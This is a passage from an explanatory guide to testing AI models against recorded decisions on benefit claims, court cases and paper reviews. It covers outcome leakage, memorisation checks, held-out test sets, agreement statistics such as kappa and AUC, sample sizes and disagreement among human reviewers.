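Ideally, the period also starts after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, because the model can't have seen the results of later claims. But those claims may not have reference answers yet. If the training data end in January 2026 and the office runs its test that December, it has eleven months of claims, few of which will have an appeal result. Experts can re-review recent claims straight away, so an office worried about memorisation has an extra reason to pay them.

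A simple random sample will contain too few difficult claims. Suppose the archive holds 10,000 claims from the period: 9,000 routine ones, 800 contested ones and 200 for rare conditions. A random sample of 200 would include about 16 contested claims and 4 rare ones. The office therefore draws 100 routine, 60 contested and 40 rare claims, and the model matches the reference answer on 90, 42 and 24 of them. Its raw score is 156 out of 200, or 78%, which understates its performance on the archive because most claims there are routine. Weighting each group by its share of the archive gives 0.90 × 90% + 0.08 × 70% + 0.02 × 60% = 87.8%. The office should also report the rate for each group, because the total doesn't show that the model matched only 60% of the rare claims.

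The office can find contested refusals by looking at appeals. To find doubtful approvals, it can look for approved claims that were checked by a supervisor or that took a reviewer unusually long to decide.

Leaving out files that are difficult to prepare can undo this work. For example, if clerks scanned the papers only when a claimant appealed, a test that uses only scanned files will cover only appealed cases. The tester should list every excluded file with the reason, and check whether those reasons apply more often to refusals than to approvals.

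### Restoring the file

A document belongs in the file if it had reached the reviewer by the time of the decision, whatever date is printed on it. A specialist's letter dated 4 November that arrived on the 20th, after the refusal, has to be removed.

Databases are harder to restore than paper because staff overwrite them. A field that now reads "closed" might have read "pending" before the decision. The tester needs the system's change log to restore the old values, and should leave out any field whose old value nobody can recover. Small clues can also reveal the outcome, such as a document named "appeal bundle", a page stamped "14 of 212", or a payment reference that the system issues only to successful claimants.

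The office can also remove too much. If the warehouse worker made an earlier claim in 2021 and the reviewer could see that the office had refused it, that refusal belongs in the file. If the office plans to show the model past decisions on other people's claims as examples, those decisions must also predate the claim being tested.

The model should have no web access during the test, even with a date filter. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, gave three models a search tool restricted to pages from before a set date. The questions concerned events after the models' training, so the answers could not come from memory. About a sixth or more of the reasoning behind the answers, weighted by its influence, still relied on later information. Date filters can let such information through because some pages carry the wrong date and publishers edit old ones. The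 forecasting company FutureSearch reports in *Backtesting with LLMs* that it saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question when it first asks the question, and later lets the model search only those pages. A benefit office needs much less, mainly dated copies of its rules and guidance.

### Text written after the decision

Outside researchers rarely get original case files and usually work from published judgments. Judges write these to explain a decision they have already made, so the text can still reveal the outcome after the final ruling is deleted.

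In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They took 33,158 individual claims, such as unfair dismissal or unpaid wages, from 13,253 judgments. Several programs predicted whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result, such as an order for more evidence. For each claim, the programs received a few words naming it and a short summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments, with instructions to leave out the outcome.

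Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law did the same prediction task, using the same text, for the 1,128 test claims. They also marked any claim whose text gave away the result. Of the 1,128 claims, 289 (25.6%) were marked by at least one student, even though the instructions for writing the summaries were meant to prevent this.

The study scores predictions by macro-F1, which gives little credit for always choosing the commonest answer. The tester first calculates an F1 score for each possible answer:

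F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrongly given + missed)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. In the first example of 200 benefit claims, the model correctly approved 48, wrongly approved 14 and wrongly refused 12. Its F1 is 96 ÷ 122 = 78.7% for "approve" and 252 ÷ 278 = 90.6% for "refuse", so its macro-F1 is 84.7%. The clerk who refuses everyone matches 70% of the reference answers, but his macro-F1 is 41.2% because his F1 is 0% for "approve" and 82.4% for "refuse".

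The best program in the tribunal study was simple. It learned from 32,030 training claims how strongly each of 5,000 three-word phrases is associated with each result. The researchers had DeepSeek, a language model, pick out the phrases that could plausibly reveal the outcome. It picked 200, or 4%, including "sought to amend" and "respondents failed to". The researchers then tested the program with only those phrases, and without them.

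| Who or what predicted | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Phrase program, all phrases | 62.3 |
| Same program, 200 phrases deleted from the test claims | 60.9 |
| Program retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Program given only the 200 phrases | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek, shown five solved examples | 54 |
| Human experts | about 51 |
| DeepSeek, no examples | 47 |

A program that used only 200 short phrases from the case summaries predicted outcomes better than two people trained in employment law. The experts had read the same summaries, but presumably had no way to learn how often each phrase goes with a win. Beating human experts on text like this is therefore no evidence of legal skill. The score of 56.1 may slightly overstate the leakage, because some of the phrases could have been written without knowing the outcome. For example, "unauthorised deduction from", which counted towards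 a win, is close to the name of a type of claim, and a worker could write it on the claim form before any hearing.

The score of 61.6 is more encouraging because the program lost less than one point when it learned without the 200 phrases, so its score did not depend on them. The rest of the text held much of the same information. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use published judgments if they check them for leakage.

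The figure does not show that the remaining text was free of revealing phrases. A law professor and a PhD student each checked 30 of the phrases without seeing DeepSeek's labels. They agreed with each other on 73%, while DeepSeek's labels matched the student's on 67% and the professor's on only 53%. The list of 200 is therefore rough, and other revealing phrases probably stayed in. The judge's choice of which facts to include is a deeper problem. A judge who has decided that a dismissal was fair will tend to describe the employer's warnings at length, and deleting phrases does not restore what the judge left out. So 61.6 is not an estimate of how well the program would do on the papers available before a hearing. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which performance fell when the researchers switched to documents written before the judgment.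 Part of that fall may have occurred because early documents can lack facts that the court learned later.

Some tests include the answer in the input. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) examined tests built from the public court registries of five European countries. One task was to say whether a Dutch document was a court judgment or an advisory opinion. A keyword search of the first 1,500 characters got 96% right, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. When Ovcharov blanked out the names of the possible answers, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5's barely changed. The gap between the best and worst of nine models grew from 0.6 points to 47.6. Leakage can therefore make a weak model look as good as a strong one, which matters to an office choosing between them.

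Predicting the outcome of French cases was much harder. For this task, the models saw only the facts section, without the ruling. The best model was right 44% of the time, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common outcome.

A benefit office can copy both of Ovcharov's checks. It can search the restored files for words such as "refused", "award" and "appeal", and try to guess the results from file names or page counts alone. If those guesses are right much more often than always guessing "refuse" would be, something in the files is revealing the outcome. Blanking out the suspicious words and running the model again shows whether the model relies on them. Neither check finds a clue that nobody thought to look for. In the Lithuanian registry, for example, every document had a website header that gave the type of case. The header came from the way the documents were collected and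 was not part of what the courts had written.

Testers can also leak the outcome through material they add to help the model. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They gave the model the facts as the court had written them up after hearing both sides. They also gave it a list of the precedents the court cited in its reasoning, a list nobody has before the judgment. Even with this help, the model was right in 17 or 18 of 22 cases, depending on the instructions, while always answering "violation" would have been right in 17.

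### Results the model may have seen in training

Restoring the file does not help if the model memorised the result in training. This risk is greater with published court rulings than with private benefit files. In early experiments, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorised human rights cases, especially famous ones. *Judge AI* used experimental case files partly for this reason.

Telling models to use only what people knew before the decision date was only partly effective in one test. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this instruction on nine models with 477 forecasting questions about politics, business and other subjects. Some of the questions had been settled before the models' training ended, and others only afterwards. The paper measured errors by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and what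 happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 90% for something that happens scores 0.01, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the instruction had worked fully, the models would have done no better on the older questions than on the newer ones, but it closed only 48% of the gap between the two.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, yet their forecasts on the older questions were still too accurate. Models built for long reasoning wrote the cleanest explanations and had the largest remaining gaps. A tester therefore can't rule out memorisation because the explanations look clean. The instruction worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics, where it closed 33%. Knowledge of heavily reported events is probably harder to suppress,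 so the problem should be smaller for an ordinary benefit claim than for a famous court case. The instruction is easy to add, so the office can include it, but not as its main protection.

**Cases decided after the training cutoff** are the best protection, because no training text can contain a result that did not yet exist. Few such cases exist, and the newest models have the fewest. The cutoff also has to be earlier than every case in the sample. Raina and colleagues used judgments published from April 2025 onwards, but GPT-5.4's training data run to the end of August 2025, so the model could have been trained on some of them. FutureSearch warns that a developer may also add newer information in a later update to the same model, although it has never seen this happen in its own tests.

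An office with both older and newer cases can compare the model's scores on them. A lower score on the newer cases may mean that the model remembered the older ones, or that the newer ones are harder. In *TEMPO*, two models did somewhat worse on legal cases from after their training than on older ones, but the two sets contained different cases. Ovcharov found that all nine models were 0.3 to 3 points less accurate on court decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023. Two of the models finished training before 2025, so they could not have seen any of the newer decisions, yet their scores fell no more than the others'. This suggests that the decisions had changed, though it does not rule out memorisation.

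Li and colleagues separated the two explanations by giving the same questions, from late 2024, to two models with different training cutoffs. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training ended in September 2024, had a worse score of 0.204. The difficulty of the questions can't explain this difference, because both models answered the same ones. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2.

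**Replacing names and citations** tests whether a model's answers depend on recognising the case. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case, and asked them to pick from five options what that case had decided. The models had clearly learned a good deal of case law, since the best one was right 74% of the time when shown only the citation, compared with 20% for guessing. But when Demir replaced every name and citation in the full passages with invented ones, the ten models' accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so most of their success did not depend on recognising the case.

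The rewritten cases need checking too. Of 500 passages that a language model rewrote, Demir discarded 94, mostly because the rewrite had changed too much. An office that changes a claimant's age or job along with her name may also change the right answer. A score that stays the same after rewriting does not rule out that the model recognized the case. Demir acknowledges that the model may have seen the passage in training, and a distinctive set of facts can identify a case without any names.

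**Asking for the result without the facts** is a more direct check. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Llama 3.3 only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" also allowed as an answer. For the day in July 2020 when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%. On average, the combined probability of "up" and "down" was well above zero for the years covered by the model's training, and fell almost to zero straight afterwards.

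A court could do the same by giving the model the parties' names and the date and asking it to choose "allowed", "dismissed" or "unknown". It should mix in some invented cases, because a model that answers "dismissed" for those as well is guessing the usual result. An answer of "unknown" is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the outcome, since it may recall the result once it sees the facts of the case. For unpublished files, the office should not put claimants' names into an outside service just to run this check.

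A related check tests for memorised wording. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) describes one for a published set of tax-law problems, in which the model must pick the original text of a problem from close paraphrases. Success suggests that the problem was in the training data, but does not show that the model used the stored answer. A model that cannot identify the original wording may still have learned the answer.

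**Claim-by-claim leakage scoring** examines the reasons the model gives. Zhang and colleagues break an explanation into single factual statements and find the earliest date anyone could have known each one. They also measure how much each statement affects the answer. Suppose the model approves the warehouse worker's claim because of the physiotherapist's measurement, the doctor's letter and the tribunal's award in 2025. The tester asks the model for the probability of approval with every combination of the three reasons, from none to all. The weight of a reason is the average change in probability when the tester adds it (its Shapley value). If the weights are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20, the award accounts for half of the total weight (0.20 ÷ 0.40), so 50% of the reasoning has leaked.

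In one real case, Joyce Hargress appealed the refusal of her claim for US Social Security disability benefits. The model Qwen3.5 had to predict the result as of 29 December 2017, and it gave her no chance of winning. All five of its reasons described a court ruling against her that did not yet exist on that date, so the leaked share was 100%. A second step removed those reasons and had the model start again from older evidence. The model then put her chance at 15%.

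Zhang and colleagues treat the first answer as recall of the known ruling, and they are probably right. But the model dated the ruling 11 January, and the court ruled on 27 February 2018. Courts usually uphold such refusals, so the model could easily have made up a ruling with the correct outcome. The method can't distinguish recall from a fabrication that happens to be correct, though neither is a good basis for a prediction.

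Leakage mattered little on average in the study's 100 legal cases. The leaked share was 11.7% when the model had only an instruction to respect the date, and removing the leaked reasons hardly changed its accuracy. A low average can still hide a case like Hargress's, so the tester should look at individual scores. The method also can detect only leakage that the model writes down, and the experiments by Li and colleagues show that a result can influence an answer without appearing in the explanation.

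### Setting cases aside and fixing the set-up

The office will want to try different prompts, but each one it tries makes the test less useful. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on the same 60 claims. If each prompt had a long-run accuracy of 85% and they made unrelated mistakes, the best of them would still probably score about 93% on those claims by luck. Real prompts make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but the best score is always somewhat too high.

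The office therefore divides its 200 claims before anyone runs the model, keeping perhaps 60 for trying things out and 140 for the final test. Each group should contain routine, contested and rare claims. Related claims have to stay in the same group. Watson and colleagues kept all claims from one judgment together, because otherwise a program could learn the facts of a dispute from one claim and use them on another. The benefit office should do the same with repeat claims by one person and claims from one household.

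The 60 trial claims can also be used to find faults in the scoring. In an earlier version of Ovcharov's test, the scoring program did not recognise Czech answers written with accents and marked them wrong, which lowered some models' accuracy by as much as 90 points. Reading a few dozen raw answers next to their marks would expose a fault like that.

Before the final test, the office records everything that could change an answer: the full prompt, the rules and other attachments, the exact model version, the settings for randomness and length of reasoning, and how the scoring program reads the reply. A product name alone is not enough, because the developer may replace the model behind it. A later version needs a new test, and possibly new cases, since its training data may include results that were not available when the old version was trained. The office should also make sure the provider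 will not train future models on the files the office submits.

The office then runs the 140 claims once. If it rewrites the prompt because of a disappointing score, those claims become trial claims, and it needs new ones for the next final test.

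## Measuring agreement with the recorded decisions

After the final run, the benefit office needs to measure how closely the model's decisions match the reviewers'. The calculations are easier to follow on real data. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews and decisions even for papers it rejects. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) used this data to test GPT-4o as an area chair, the senior researcher who reads a paper's reviews and recommends whether to accept it. The model received the human reviews and scores, but not the paper itself, and answered only 1 for accept or 0 for reject.

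The researchers drew 300 papers from the 2025 conference, but 70 had no decision to compare with because their authors withdrew them after the first reviews. Authors presumably withdraw papers that reviewers disliked, so the remaining 230 contain fewer easy rejections. People accepted 46.5% of the 230, compared with about 32% of all submissions that year. A benefit office will have a similar gap if claimants withdraw claims before a decision.

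| | People: accept | People: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: accept** | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| **Model: reject** | 63 | 123 | 186 |
| **Total** | 107 | 123 | 230 |

### Agreement beyond chance

The model agreed with the recorded decisions on 167 of 230 papers (44 + 123), or 72.6%. Rejecting every paper would have matched 123 decisions, or 53.5%, which is 19 points lower.

Cohen's kappa uses a different baseline, the agreement we would expect if the model and the people each accepted as many papers as they did here but chose them at random.

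1. People accepted 46.5% of papers and the model accepted 19.1%. By chance, both would accept 0.465 × 0.191 = 8.9% of papers.
2. People rejected 53.5% and the model rejected 80.9%. By chance, both would reject 0.535 × 0.809 = 43.2%.
3. Chance agreement is therefore 8.9% + 43.2% = 52.1%.
4. Kappa = (0.726 − 0.521) ÷ (1 − 0.521) = 0.43.

The model achieved 43% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Reports often label ranges of kappa with words such as "slight" or "excellent", but Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) caution in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* that these ranges are somewhat arbitrary.

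A different sample of 230 papers would have given a slightly different result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for this uncertainty. The standard error of a rate p measured on n cases is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), which here is √(0.726 × 0.274 ÷ 230) = 2.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 78%. If the researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% interval for kappa is roughly 0.31 to 0.55. These intervals account only for sampling error, not for leakage or mistakes in the recorded decisions.

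### Disagreements that all run one way

All 63 disagreements are papers that people accepted and the model rejected, which the 72.6% agreement rate doesn't show. If the model and the people were equally strict, their disagreements would split about evenly, and 63 in the same direction would be as unlikely as a coin landing the same way 63 times in a row. McNemar's test is the formal version of this check. A benefit office that replaced its reviewers with a model that was stricter to the same degree would make 59% fewer awards.

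Kappa does not show this either. People also accepted all 44 papers that the model accepted, so its kappa of 0.43 is the highest possible for a model that accepts only 44. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting this maximum next to the observed kappa. When the two are equal, as here, all the disagreement comes from one side accepting more often than the other. It also helps to report agreement separately for acceptances and rejections. Here, the model matched 41% of the acceptances and 100% of the rejections.

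If a false refusal is twice as bad as a false approval, the model's weighted error total is 63 × 2 = 126. Accepting all 230 papers without reading them would produce 123 false approvals, for a slightly better total of 123.

### A misplaced cut-off or a poor ranking

The model may have ranked the papers well but used too high a cut-off for acceptance, in which case lowering it would fix the problem. Or it may be unable to distinguish the better papers among the 186 rejected ones, in which case a lower cut-off would mostly replace false refusals with false approvals.

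One-word answers can't show how well the model ranks the papers it rejected. Suppose it had to accept 63 more, to match the number that people accepted. With a perfect ranking, it would pick the right 63 and agreement would rise to 100%. If it picked at random, about 21 would be right and 42 wrong, and agreement would fall to 64%.

The tester needs a score from the model for each case, for example from 0 to 100, to make two checks. The first is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen approved case has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off for approval. For the second check, the tester chooses a new cut-off on the trial cases so that the model approves as often as people do, then measures agreement on the final test cases.

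Recent models often rank papers better than their default decisions suggest. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 rejected far more papers than it accepted, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned the same way, although both had a relatively high AUC. Adjusting the cut-off generally improved their accuracy. A model can also accept too many papers. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) tested his own company's reviewing product on 300 ICLR submissions, half of which the conference had accepted. The version that used GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC of 0.82, but it scored 241 of the papers at 64 or more out of 100, so a cut-off of 60, which might look natural, would have accepted at least 80% of the sample.

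If a model ranks cases poorly, changing its cut-off won't produce good agreement. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, rate 11,513 ICLR papers from their abstracts. They counted a paper as accepted if its average human score was at least 6 out of 10. When they applied the same cut-off to the model's ratings, kappa was 0.004. When they moved the model's cut-off so that it rejected as many papers as people did, kappa rose only to 0.112, and the model was still less accurate than rejecting every paper.

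Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers directly, and it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of how good human reviewers thought they were. So the same model was too strict as an area chair and too lenient as a reviewer. An office can't assume that a cut-off tuned for one task will suit another.

The area-chair test should also have compared GPT-4o with a simple rule that accepts every paper whose average reviewer score is above some threshold. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) reports that ranking papers by that average alone gives an AUC of about 0.955 for the 2019 and 2021 conferences. The rule might well have beaten GPT-4o, which was also given the reviewer scores. An office whose files already contain an assessor's score should test the same kind of rule.

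### When nearly all cases go one way

Kappa can be low even when two deciders agree on most cases. Kowalska and colleagues illustrate this with two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether dogs were fit for breeding. The first column of figures below gives their real judgments on the left eyes of 60 dogs, including seven disagreements. In the second, Kowalska and colleagues kept the number of disagreements the same but made the two answers about equally common.

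| | Real judgments | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| **Both say fit** | 52 | 27 |
| **Only the first says fit** | 6 | 6 |
| **Only the second says fit** | 1 | 1 |
| **Both say unfit** | 1 | 26 |
| **Agreement rate** | 88% | 88% |
| **Expected by chance** | 86% | 50% |
| **Kappa** | 0.18 | 0.77 |

Two people who each call almost every dog fit will agree most of the time by chance, which leaves them little room to agree more often than chance predicts. Kappa can even be negative when raw agreement is high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time.

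The low kappa is a fair warning, even though statisticians call this result a paradox. Of the eight dogs that either specialist called unfit, both called only one unfit. For a grant that 5% of applicants receive, a low kappa may likewise mean that the model and the reviewers rarely choose the same people. But kappa is unstable when it depends on so few cases. If the first specialist had changed one answer to agree that a second dog was unfit, kappa would have doubled to 0.35. When decisions are this lopsided, the office should publish all four counts and the agreement on each kind of decision, and treat kappa as secondary.

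Kappa also depends on how many borderline cases are in the sample. Huang and Zhou tested a method that ranks papers by comparing them in pairs. Its kappa was 0.267 on 232 papers spread evenly across the range of quality, but 0.076 on the full set, where more papers were near the borderline, although the acceptance rate was almost the same in both. An office that deliberately included extra contested claims in its sample should therefore weight its four counts to match the archive's proportions before it calculates kappa.

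### Probabilities the office can act on

If the office plans to send uncertain claims to a person, it needs to know when the model is uncertain. A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Suppose the model gives each of 50 claims an 80% chance of approval. If reviewers approved about 40 of them, the model is well calibrated at that level, and if they approved 30, it is overconfident.

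With calibrated probabilities, the office can set the cut-off according to how bad each kind of error is. If a false refusal is four times as bad as a false approval, the office should approve any claim that has more than a 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20% chance of being approved in the reference answer. At exactly 20%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for refusing and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for approving.

A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. In an office that approves 30% of claims, a model that gives every claim a 30% chance of approval is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate likely approvals from likely denials, so the office should also check the AUC. Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Konan and colleagues trained their own models to predict paper decisions, and after an adjustment the models' confidence matched their accuracy. But half of the papers in that test had been accepted.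 A paper with a 50% chance there would have only a 30% chance in a pool where 30% are accepted.

### Graded scores

Many grant-makers score applications and fund them from the top down until the money runs out, so the order matters more than the scores. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders match, from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for opposite orders. Suppose reviewers rank five applications 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks the same five 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 4. Because there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8.

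*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to 2,267 applications to two UK research councils from 2023. Because the applications were confidential, the team ran six small and medium-sized models inside a secure system with no internet connection. The team gave the models only the sections on the project's vision and approach, while the human reviewers had the full application. They requested up to ten scores per application, using slightly different prompts, and averaged them.

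The models gave higher scores than people did, and their scores varied less. In one call for applications, reviewers averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.82, while the best model, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Thelwall and colleagues therefore compared only the order of the scores and ignored exact matches. Gemma's correlation was 0.26 with the average reviewer score and 0.17 with the scores that members of the funding panel gave before they met.

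To make these figures easier to picture, the team also calculated Kendall's tau, which compares applications two at a time. If the average reviewer is right, someone who used Gemma's scores to pick the better of two applications would choose correctly 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gemma's average correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between two reviewers. Its average correlation with a single panel member was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two panel members. Panel members had read the same reviews before scoring and Gemma had not, which may explain part of the larger gap.

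Thelwall and colleagues conclude that the models are too weak to replace the panel, but might replace one of the first reviewers, provide a second opinion, or help pick out the weakest applications for quick rejection. They also caution that experts may recognise the importance of a new problem, such as an emerging virus, that a model undervalues, and that applicants may start writing for the model. The missing sections probably lowered the correlations, and larger models might do better.

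A correlation across all applications isn't enough to support quick rejection, because it doesn't show how many good applications are at the bottom of the model's list. A funder should also count how many of the applications it funded would have been in the model's lowest tenth or fifth. Georgantas did this for conference papers and found that people had accepted about 10% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth. Whether a funder could tolerate that loss depends on how carefully somebody checks the rejections.

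### How many cases to test

To choose a sample size, the office guesses the agreement rate p and picks the margin of error m it will accept. The number of cases needed is p × (1 − p) × (1.96 ÷ m)². For an agreement rate of about 85% and a margin of 5 points, this is 0.85 × 0.15 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 196. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

| What the office wants to estimate | Expected rate | Margin | Cases needed |
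|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall agreement** | 85% | 5 points | 196 claims |
| **Overall agreement** | 85% | 3 points | 545 claims |
| **Agreement in one subgroup** | 80% | 10 points | 62 claims from that subgroup |
| **False refusals among claims that deserve approval** | 20% | 5 points | 246 such claims |

The sample size for the last row is the easiest to underestimate. If 30% of claims deserve approval, the office needs a random sample of about 820 claims to get 246 that do. The 140 claims the office set aside for the final test would give a margin of about 6 points on overall agreement. Only about 42 of those claims would deserve approval, so the margin on false refusals would be 12 points.

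Each subgroup needs its own calculation, and comparing two subgroups takes more cases than measuring either one. Sharma and colleagues used word frequencies to detect which area chairs had probably written their decisions with a language model's help. GPT-4o agreed with 76.9% of the 108 decisions that seemed to have been written without such help and 68.9% of the other 122. The 8-point difference has a margin of error of 11 points, so it could be due to chance. Comparisons of error rates by ethnicity or sex have the same problem, and drawing extra cases from small groups is usually the easiest remedy.

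The usual formula is unreliable for small groups. If the model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the office could be certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval instead, which standard statistical software can calculate. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

Comparing two models is easier if both decide the same claims, because the office can then look only at the claims where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose there are 20 such claims out of 140, and model A is right on 14 of them and model B on 6. Model A leads by 5.7 points, but the margin of error is 6.2 points, so the office still can't be sure that A is better. Miller calculates, under assumptions he considers reasonable, that a test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3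 points.

All these figures are calculated as if the cases were unrelated. Ten claims from one household may share the same difficulty, so they provide less information than ten unrelated claims. In one reading test, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the margin of error.

**Rare, serious errors** need the largest samples. If the model makes no errors of a given kind in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of such errors is about 3 ÷ n. For example, a model with a 1% error rate would get through 300 cases without an error only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. In the ICLR test, none of the model's 44 acceptances was wrong, but the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 3 ÷ 44, or about 7%.

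Suppose the benefit office wants to be confident that the model wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of terminally ill claimants. It needs 300 such claims that deserve approval, and the model must approve every one. If one file in 50 holds such a claim, the office has to search about 15,000 files. A model that wrongly refuses 0.5% would still fail this test 78% of the time, by making at least one error. After one error, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the office needs about 470 claims to stay below 1%. If the archive doesn't hold that many, the office can add constructed cases or have a person decide every claim of this kind.

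## Allowing for error and disagreement among human reviewers

If a different reviewer had decided the warehouse worker's case, the recorded decision might have been "approve", and the model's answer would have counted as agreement instead of disagreement. The agreement rate therefore depends partly on who decided each case. Before the benefit office can interpret the model's score, it needs to know how often its own reviewers would agree with one another.

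### How often qualified people disagree

TRAC, a research organisation that publishes US immigration court data, compares judges' asylum decisions over the six years to August 2025. The widest gap within one court was in San Francisco, where one judge granted asylum in 4.8% of cases and another in 97.1%. The judges decided different cases, and TRAC notes that grant rates also depend on the types of case a judge hears, whether the applicants are in detention, which countries they come from, whether they have lawyers and the policy in force. Differences in caseload seem unlikely to explain the whole 92-point gap, but the figures can't show how much of it comes from the judges.

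Grant rates also change over time. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half While Wide Disparities Found* (2025), the share of asylum seekers who won their cases fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% in August 2025. A model that imitated the 2024 decisions perfectly would probably seem far too generous when tested against decisions from a year later.

Measuring disagreement directly requires two sets of people to decide the same cases. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, arranged this in 2014. The organisers picked about 170 of 1,678 submissions and split the reviewers at random into two groups. They divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the right expertise. Each group then decided on the chosen papers independently. The groups disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%.

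*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) reports that the conference repeated the experiment in 2021. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, an average of 22.7%, and they disagreed on about 23% of papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees that each picked 22.7% of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%, so the real committees were more consistent than random selection, but not hugely so. Some of the disagreements were narrow. The rate falls to 16.0% if a rejection counts as consistent with an acceptance that the other committee marked as doubtful, and a doubtful rejection counts as consistent with an ordinary acceptance.

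A noise audit uses the same design on an institution's own staff, who decide identical files without consulting one another. *(De)Noise* (2024) lists research that found people disagreeing with one another in criminal sentencing, job evaluations and property valuations. It distinguishes this from inconsistency within one person, who may decide the same case differently on different days. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, gives some reasons why one person's decisions vary: people learn as they work, the circumstances around them change, and they lose concentration or burn out.

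The benefit office can measure both kinds. It gives 100 old claims to two reviewers each, then gives the same reviewers the same claims six months later with the names changed. Suppose the two reviewers differ on 24 claims, and on average a reviewer's second answer differs from the first on 10. About 10 of the 24 disagreements are then no more than one person's ordinary variation, and the other 14 come from differences between people. Training reviewers to apply the same standard would mainly reduce the 14. (Models also vary from run to run, which the office has to measure separately.)

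Most archives hold only one decision per case, so they contain no direct evidence of disagreement. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate it indirectly. They train a program to predict the recorded decisions, then calculate how much each reviewer's past decisions influenced each prediction. If a prediction has high confidence because of many reviewers' decisions, those reviewers probably treat that kind of case alike. If the confidence comes from only one or two reviewers' decisions, the archive can't show what the others would do. The method allows for reviewers seeing different cases, as hotline workers on night shifts do. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may be consistent because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, which the data alone can't rule out.

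### The highest score an accurate model can expect

Reviewers' mistakes limit how well even a perfect model can score. Suppose the recorded decision is right with probability r and the model is right with probability a. On a yes-or-no question, the two agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to err on the claims the reviewers got wrong than on the others, then:

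expected agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

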